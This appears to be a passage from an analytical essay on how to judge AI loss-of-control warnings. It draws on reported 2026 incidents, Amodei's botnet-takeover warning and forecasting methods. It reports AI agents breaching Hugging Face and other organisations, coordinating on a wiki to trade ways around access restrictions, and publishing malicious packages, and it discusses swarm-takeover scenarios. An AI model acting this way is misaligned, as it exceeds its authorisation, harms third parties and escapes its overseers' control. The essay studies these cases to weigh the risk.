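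The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI realised only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, the people who could have switched the agents off did not know that they needed to. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. The UN panel's summary lists the systems affected but gives no financial cost.

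Anthropic found similar failures in its own tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), three of its models broke into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The earliest cases were in April, more than two months before the company disclosed them. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

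A case in Australia is much less well documented. El Cronista's *UN*, which carries a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, lists security breaches in the country's public healthcare system among the summer's incidents. It says that independent researchers discovered the breaches before the technology companies did, but it doesn't explain what the agents did, how anyone stopped them or what damage the breaches caused. The report is therefore weak evidence about how AI agents behave, though it raises the same concern as the Hugging Face case, in which the victim noticed before the developer.

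### How people regained control in earlier cases

People have lost control of fast or self-copying technology before, and three well-documented cases show what helped them recover it.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but it kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected until they were too slow to use. It reached perhaps 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected. A friend of Morris posted anonymous instructions for stopping it, but network trouble delayed the message for more than a day. Specialists at several universities analyzed the program and circulated fixes within about two days. The US General Accounting Office reported cost estimates from $100,000 to $10 million. A court convicted Morris, and the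 American government funded a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

The stock market crash of May 2010 was much faster. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, American regulators traced it partly to one firm's program, which was selling about $4.1 billion of futures (contracts to trade at a later date) without regard to price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, while many ordinary buyers withdrew. An automatic rule then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to recover. The pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem, but it gave buyers a chance to return. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

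In spring 2004 two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, a dangerous lung disease that had stopped spreading among people the previous year. Chinese officials blamed virus samples that staff had wrongly believed to be dead. One of the researchers, a student, travelled home by train while ill, and her mother, who looked after her, died. Nine people fell ill in all. Doctors took about four weeks to recognise the outbreak. Health workers then isolated the patients and monitored hundreds of their contacts, and by mid-May the World Health Organization considered the outbreak contained.

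| Case | Time until people regained control | What made recovery possible |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About two days for the first fixes | Experts could study copies, and owners could disconnect machines |
| Stock market crash, 2010 | Under an hour | An automatic pause, and buyers who came back |
| SARS in Beijing, 2004 | About eight weeks | Patients spread the virus mainly once they were visibly ill |
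| Hugging Face, 2026 | More than a week | OpenAI ran the agents and could stop them once it had identified them |

How these cases ended depended on more than speed. The crash was the fastest, but people recovered from it soonest because a safeguard already in place didn't require anyone to understand the problem. SARS spread slowly enough that doctors could lose a month and still contain it. The 1977 influenza strain spread around the world because people can pass on flu before they feel ill.

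As with the worm, nobody outside could ask the operator of the Hugging Face agents to stop them until someone worked out who the operator was. But the agents depended on computers that OpenAI controlled, while the worm ran on machines belonging to thousands of owners. An agent able to pay for its own computing elsewhere would be more like the worm, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that ability, among others, unreliable.

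### Early signs or ordinary accidents

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, sees the Hugging Face incident as an early sign of the predicted failure. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human".

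This doesn't contradict the February report, which counts a loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI lost control for several days by the panel's definition, but not by the February report's.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the incident was a familiar failure of security and oversight. In their view, the system did what it was built to do, and harmful shortcuts naturally followed because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly. They object to the panel's suggestion that agents "willingly" made sacrifices for the group, because a model's written reasoning is only likely text given its training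 and input. They would rather hold companies legally liable than debate disputed catastrophes.

Tucker and colleagues are right that talk of runaway agents can distract from who chose the test conditions, and that courts don't need a theory of machine minds to award damages. Uuk and colleagues cite a similar caution from other researchers, who compare studies of scheming AI with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists read too much into what their animals did. But the mechanism Tucker and colleagues describe is very close to the one Wiener warned about in 1960, in which a machine does what its goal rewards instead of what people wanted, and it doesn't require a human-like mind. Their explanation therefore supports part of the warning, even though they reject the panel's presentation of it.

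The panel accepts much of the ordinary explanation. In its press release, it calls neglected basic cybersecurity the default interpretation. Its brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, lists failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response. But the brief also distinguishes random mistakes, which become rarer as a system improves, from actions that consistently serve an unwanted goal, which greater ability can make worse. The two sides could therefore measure whether failures become rarer or worse as systems improve, and several other observations would also help to decide between their explanations.

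| What to observe | Would favour an early sign | Would favour ordinary accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches per thousand test runs, after companies repair their security | Stay high or rise as models improve | Fall and stay low as models improve |
| Time before the developer notices | Gets longer with newer models | Gets shorter |
| What happens when people stop the agents | Copies keep running or restart elsewhere | Everything stops |
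| Where breaches happen | In everyday work under clear instructions | Mainly in hacking tests with reduced safeguards |

On the last two rows, the well-documented cases look more like accidents. They happened during security tests, and none of the published findings describes agents that kept running after their operators shut them down. El Cronista reports that Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, two AI safety organisations, told a conference that there had been no catastrophe because of luck or the models' narrow goals. They may be right, but developers can also choose to give models narrow goals.

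The nine-day delay at OpenAI points the other way, though one delay can't show a trend. Judging the first row requires the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents. Four breaches in a thousand runs would be alarming, while four in ten million might reflect a few badly configured machines. Companies also run more tests every month, so the count could rise even as each test becomes safer. The panel warns in its preliminary report, quoted by Rudaw, that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The same is true of human employees, so a rate would be more informative than a guarantee. OpenAI and Anthropic could calculate one if they published how many test runs they carry out, how many agents crossed a boundary and how long staff took to notice.

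## How to judge a warning that cannot yet be checked

Counting breaches per test run would show how well companies control their current AI agents, but it would show much less about a permanent loss of control. Calibration and Brier scores can't assess forecasts of that loss either, because they need many similar questions. It would be a single, unlikely event, perhaps decades away, and in the worst case nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

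Clients who act on a bad forecast waste their money whether or not anyone checks it later. Some professional futurists nevertheless say that accuracy matters less than people think. Hines argues in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* that a forecast's eventual outcome hardly matters, because clients act on it, or fail to, at about the time it is made. He is right that people should judge a decision by what the decision-maker knew at the time, but clients still need some way to recognise a bad forecast before they act on it.

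Hines's own grading shows how difficult that is. In 2009 he reviewed 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in 1997. One was that energy use per person in rich countries would fall by 34% from its 1990 level. He marked it "on track" even though he admitted that it would not happen if present trends continued. In the United States, it fell by less than a fifth.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

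A warning can also look wrong because people listened to it. The usual example is the year 2000 computer problem. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many programs would read "00" as 1900 and might miscalculate a pension or reject a credit card. The US Commerce Department estimated that companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs in the United States alone. When 2000 came, little went wrong. Power stations and aircraft kept running, though a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

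Engineers could check the warning about the year 2000 computer bug in advance by setting a computer's clock forward, and many programs failed this test. The claim that programs were faulty was therefore true, though the predictions of general collapse were probably exaggerated. Many people concluded afterwards that the warning had been a false alarm. Italy and Russia had spent far less than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American money was wasted. But those countries depended less on old, custom software, and they could use corrected programs that others had paid for.

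The absence of a disaster can be weak evidence against a warning, as an invented example shows. Suppose an alarmist sees a 30% chance of disaster if nobody acts and a 3% chance if people do, while a sceptic sees a 1% chance either way. An observer finds the two equally believable, and no disaster happens. If nobody acted, the observer's confidence in the alarmist should fall from 50% to about 41%, because the alarmist gave this outcome a 70% chance and the sceptic gave it 99%. If people did act, it should fall only to about 49.5%, because the alarmist gave this outcome a 97% chance, almost the same as the sceptic's 99%.

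The same difficulty applies to the pauses of 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In late September, the company stopped training its most capable systems. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The company resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

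GPT-6.1 Astra was withheld, so the absence of a public disaster doesn't show whether it was dangerous or only a disappointing product. OpenAI could still learn something about the decision to withhold it by running the model in a sealed environment alongside its successor and counting how often each one exceeds its instructions. That would show whether the newer model behaves better in tests, but not what the older one would have done with millions of users.

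### Scoring forecasters against each other

When there is no outcome to score, organisers can reward forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock described this method, reciprocal scoring, in a 2021 paper of that name. In a simple version:

1. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate.
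2. Both groups study the same question, such as the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.
3. Each person predicts the other group's median answer.
4. Whoever comes closest wins the most money.

The forecasters can't ask the other group what it thinks, so their best guide to its answer is the evidence both groups can read. This gives them a reason to study that evidence carefully.

Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions that would resolve soon. People rewarded this way were about as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people without such incentives. They also used the method to estimate how many deaths different Covid-19 policies would prevent, which nobody could check directly.

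Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to work hard on a question, but it can't expose an error that nearly everyone makes. On the Mathematical Olympiad question that superforecasters got so wrong in 2022, for example, someone who reported an honest 60% would have lost money under this method, while someone who guessed that the others would say about 2% would have won money. The good results also come from short-range questions, on which forecasters had already learned from experience what tends to happen.

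### Choosing earlier signs

Another substitute is to ask about something nearer that would change the long-range estimate. A good indicator needs to resolve within a few years, and forecasters should expect to change their minds when it does. They can work out how much before they know the answer:

Expected change = q × |P(X | yes) − P(X)| + (1 − q) × |P(X | no) − P(X)|

X is the distant event, q is the chance that the answer to the nearer question is yes, and the vertical bars mean the size of each difference, whether it is positive or negative. For example, a forecaster might give permanent loss of control a 5% chance.

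| Question about the next two years | Chance of yes | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system score over 90% on a new coding test? | 80% | 5.25% | 4% | 0.4 points |
| Will an AI agent keep running for a month after its operators try to stop it? | 10% | 14% | 4% | 1.8 points |

The forecaster would learn more than four times as much from the question about stopping an agent, even though the answer is probably no. The coding test would get more news coverage, but the forecaster already expects a high score, and a high score is weak evidence about control.

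In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts can find better questions. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions whose answers, the interviewees said, would change their views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from each answer about extinction from AI by 2100. By their estimates, the interview questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. This is encouraging, but it rests on eight people's predictions of how they would change their own minds. People may also learn little from a question that is much better than a poor one, as the Institute's 2023 search for cruxes showed.

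Forecasters' records on nearer questions also give some idea of whom to trust about later ones. Open Philanthropy's review of Tetlock's work on expert prediction found that accuracy declined towards chance on questions three to five years ahead, but by less than the reviewer had expected. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a column in a computing magazine, is too harsh in reporting that the 284 experts Tetlock studied did no better than random guessing across 27,450 predictions.

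In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues reported on expert forecasts of events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range. That is a reason to prefer forecasters who have done well on nearer questions about the same subject. The finding may apply less well to AI, which may change faster than the list of nuclear powers.

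### Forecasts with an "if"

The computing column argues that forecasts fail partly because human decisions change the outcome and nobody can predict those decisions, a cause it says people underestimate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern the systems, so he rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

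If that is right, forecasters should state what they assume about people's choices. In a conditional forecast, they give one probability if a policy goes ahead and another if it doesn't. When the date arrives, the organisers score the forecast whose condition came true and discard the other. Someone who warned of a 30% risk without precautions would then not look foolish if people took precautions and nothing happened.

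Experiments give the best evidence that people can make such forecasts, because researchers see what happens under every condition. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid online workers to press keys, tested different ways of motivating them, and asked 208 academics to predict the results. The correlation between the average forecasts and the results was 0.77. But predicting how a small payment affects typing is much easier than predicting how a treaty would affect AI.

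Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because governments act most often when they already see danger. Suppose that a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and that government action always halves the risk.

| Technology | Chance that government acts | Risk if it acts | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Fairly safe | 20% | 1% | 2% |

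A perfectly accurate forecaster who doesn't know which kind of technology it is would give a 16.2% chance of disaster if the government acts and 9.6% if it doesn't. The policy reduces the danger in every case, but it appears to increase it because governments act more often when the danger is greater, just as houses visited by fire engines burn down more often than other houses. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking about a decision made at random, or by stating the evidence that officials will have when they decide. Neither is easy for a decision that governments make only once.

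### When the argument itself may be wrong

Reassuring estimates raise a different problem, because the argument that produced a very small number may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction in *Probing the Improbable* (2010):

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report usually gives only the risk of disaster if its reasoning is correct. The reader also needs the chance that the reasoning is wrong, and an estimate of the risk in that case.

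Suppose a report claims that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that without it the risk would be one in a thousand. The calculation is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of error, so the real risk is about a thousand times the stated one. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly help. A second argument would, provided it didn't share the first one's mistakes. If each had one chance in a thousand of being flawed, both would fail only once in a million, and the contribution from error would fall to one in a billion.

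Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create something that would destroy the earth. They distinguished errors in a calculation from errors in the model or the theory behind it. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the earth's loss of heat to calculate that it was between 20 and 400 million years old. The earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old. Thomson's mathematics was good, but he modelled the earth as a solid body that cooled only by conduction.

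A flawed argument for safety doesn't mean that disaster will follow. If the reader above thought the experiment would carry a risk of only one in a million without the argument, the total risk would be about two in a billion, only double the stated risk. Much of the disagreement is therefore about P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody can calculate from the argument itself.

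The formula also applies to alarming arguments. Someone might claim a 50% chance of disaster. A reader who gives the argument a 20% chance of being sound, and would otherwise estimate 1%, would get 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 10.8%. Doubt about an argument moves very high or very low estimates towards what the reader would have believed without it.

### Acting on a small probability

A person can think that a disaster probably won't happen and still pay to prevent it, as anyone with fire insurance does. The expected-cost rule says to act when

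p × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss that acting would avoid and C is the cost of acting. Suppose a company can delay an AI model at a cost of $2 billion. The model might cause $500 billion of damage, and the delay would prevent 60% of it, so L is $300 billion. With a probability of 1%, the delay avoids an expected loss of $3 billion and is worth its cost. With a probability of 0.5% it avoids only $1.5 billion and isn't. The break-even point is 2/300, or about 0.67%.

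Under this rule, people who disagree about the risk can sometimes agree about what to do. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support the delay. They would need to settle their dispute only if the break-even point lay between their estimates.

The rule works badly when the possible loss has no limit. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks for his victim's wallet and promises a fantastic reward the next day. However unlikely the victim thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Multiplying a tiny, unsupported probability by the value of humanity's whole future can justify almost anything in the same way. The calculation deserves attention only if there is evidence for the probability and it includes any chance that the precaution itself leads to a catastrophe.

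### Precaution and its risks

Governments often have no reliable probability to put into the rule, and the precautionary principle is a response to this. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They could still delay for other reasons. A stricter version, which activists and scientists adopted at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the new activity.

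The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. People who think the principle gives clear advice have usually noticed only some of the risks. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market avoids its side effects, but patients may die without it. A country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution.

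Amodei acknowledges this difficulty in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 case for slowing down. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of an illness for which doctors found a cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many people would die because of a year's delay. He argues that an extra year or two of safety work would be worth it because it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

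Sunstein accepts precaution in some cases. When people face a possible catastrophe and can't assign probabilities, he thinks they may reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, provided they don't give up too much to do so. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set similar conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) and added that the threat must be realistic. Both versions suit a ban on creating mirror bacteria, which would require giving up little at present. They are less useful for general-purpose AI, because stopping it and continuing with it both have bad worst cases.

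### Whether to use the probabilities at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a "normal" technology, consider three ways to justify a probability of extinction from AI. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are none. The second is to calculate from well-tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, but a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a risk of 1% from a risk of one in a million. They also argue that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject.

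Their criticism of the numbers is largely right. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* notes that experts have no widely accepted estimate of when a catastrophe might happen or how likely one is. It quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

However, a government that refuses to use a probability still makes an assumption about it. If it does nothing about AI, it is acting as though the expected loss is smaller than the cost of precautions. Governments also make decisions about wars and nuclear deterrence without reliable probabilities. A rough range may be enough to decide on a policy. If serious estimates of the probability of disaster run from 0.1% to 20%, a precaution is sensible if it breaks even at 0.01% but not if it breaks even at 50%. The estimates don't settle whether to take a precaution that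 breaks even at 5%, and officials who claim otherwise are overstating what they know.

The objection about freedom is harder to answer, and it matters more as policies become more restrictive. Requiring a company to report security breaches needs much less justification than forbidding people to do research. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and people who are more worried often recommend similar ones. Stix and colleagues, for example, decline to estimate the probability of loss of control and propose that operators give each AI system only the tools and permissions it needs. A company has reason to do that even if it is only worried about another deleted database.

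### Five questions for a warning

Anyone who hears a new warning can ask these questions before its date arrives:

- Is it dated and specific enough for a stranger to decide later whether it came true?
- Does it explain, step by step, how the harm would happen, so that people can test some of the steps now?
- What would refute it? Stix and colleagues argue that society is very likely to face a threat of losing control eventually. Without a date, no number of quiet years could prove them wrong.
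- What is the source's record on similar questions, and what does the source gain if people believe the warning?
- What would it cost to act if the warning is false? The cost includes lost trust as well as money, since people who hear too many false alarms may ignore a true one.

A poor answer doesn't make a warning false. Someone who gains from a warning may still be right, and a vague warning may describe a real danger. But the answers help people decide how much to believe the warning and which precautions are worth taking now.

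### Joy's warning

Joy's 2000 article gave dates for several technologies but none for the disaster, so he could still say that uncontrolled replication lies ahead. His account of the mechanism was much better because he broke it into parts that others could examine. For example, the trial with laboratory novices tested his claim that knowledge alone is enough.

He didn't say what would change his mind. He could have committed to worrying less about misuse if, for example, well-informed amateurs repeatedly failed to make a dangerous organism. He had no obvious way to profit from giving up such research, which counts slightly in his favour.

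Joy's remedy is weakest when judged by what it would give up. Relinquishing whole lines of knowledge would mean losing whatever they might have produced, and nobody could have listed those losses in 2000. Genetic engineering, for example, later made several Covid-19 vaccines possible. Because the potential loss is so large and uncertain, the expected-cost rule supports broad relinquishment only for someone who is fairly confident of disaster. A much smaller probability can justify a narrow limit on one dangerous experiment, because far less would be lost. People could therefore take Joy's concern seriously without accepting his solution.

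### Amodei's warning

On 12 September 2026 Amodei wrote that he worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely. He imagined a swarm more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face but similarly misaligned.

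The warning covers March to September 2027, but Anthropic's CEO wrote only that a swarm of AI agents *could* be *capable* of a takeover, so if none happened by then, that wouldn't show he was wrong. It is also unclear what taking over "the entire internet" would mean. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify calls such a takeover nearly impossible, because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and says it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. The Conficker worm infected perhaps ten million computers in 2008 and 2009, a serious problem but a small part of the internet.

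Recent events support some parts of the mechanism. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that were supposed to have only read access to the internet. They used a neglected German programmers' wiki to exchange answers and ways around restrictions, leaving about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities. Franzen also cites a Reuters report that researchers had linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a widely used software repository. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few popular software suppliers to have a global effect.

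Amodei doesn't explain how such a swarm would keep running. An ordinary botnet costs little to maintain because each hijacked device needs only a small program, but Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out that a swarm needs AI models and the computing power to run them. A company that supplies the model can cut off the swarm's access, and attackers who use a freely available model have to pay for computing. The agents could steal computing power, but they would need a great deal of it, and the owners might notice. Sabin also notes that the Hugging Face agents had their safety classifiers switched off. These objections are stronger against a lasting takeover than against a brief but damaging attack, since a swarm could do great damage without running for long.

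Amodei doesn't name a result that would refute the warning either. One candidate would be independent tests in which the newest agents, with their normal safeguards on, repeatedly failed to keep themselves running on computers outside their operator's control. If they failed by a wide margin in mid-2027, his time limit would look much too short.

His record on short deadlines is mixed. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By his own account this soon became true inside Anthropic, but it wasn't true across the software industry. If the botnet warning has the same fault, what he describes may still happen, but later than he predicts.

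His interests are mixed as well. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of the listing, while others thought it far too mild. Warning that a product is dangerous can make it sound powerful, and common rules might suit a company that is already ahead. But a real slowdown would cost Anthropic revenue, and telling investors that the industry's product may cause enormous damage could deter them from buying shares.

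Anthropic's response to the warning is also a clue to how seriously it takes the danger. Its first commitment was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which, as Franzen points out, is not a pause. In late November Amodei added a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help improve future AI. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this absurdly small. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop instead of slowing down a little. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of models to reach a decisive level of capability. The six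 waits would total 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei said would help. Amodei calls the wait a small first step and an experiment, so it doesn't prove that he is insincere, but it isn't yet a response on the scale of the danger he describes.

The cost of a false alarm depends on the precaution taken. If the botnet would cause $300 billion in damage, outside evaluators who cost the industry $300 million and prevented a tenth of that damage would be worth having if the probability of the attack were above 1%. If a coordinated slowdown cost $200 billion and prevented half the damage, the botnet alone couldn't justify it even if the attack were certain. These costs and benefits are invented, but they show why the two proposals need separate arguments. The case for a slowdown has to depend mainly on the larger harms that Amodei expects from more powerful systems later.

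If nothing happens by September 2027, the result will be hard to interpret, because companies have already responded. OpenAI has cut off its models' internet access during training, which makes another escape less likely. Forecasters can still make the warning easier to judge by writing down a clearer version now. They could ask whether AI agents acting without anyone's permission will control at least a million devices for 30 days by 12 September 2027. They could then give two probabilities, one assuming companies keep their new restrictions and the other assuming they drop them.
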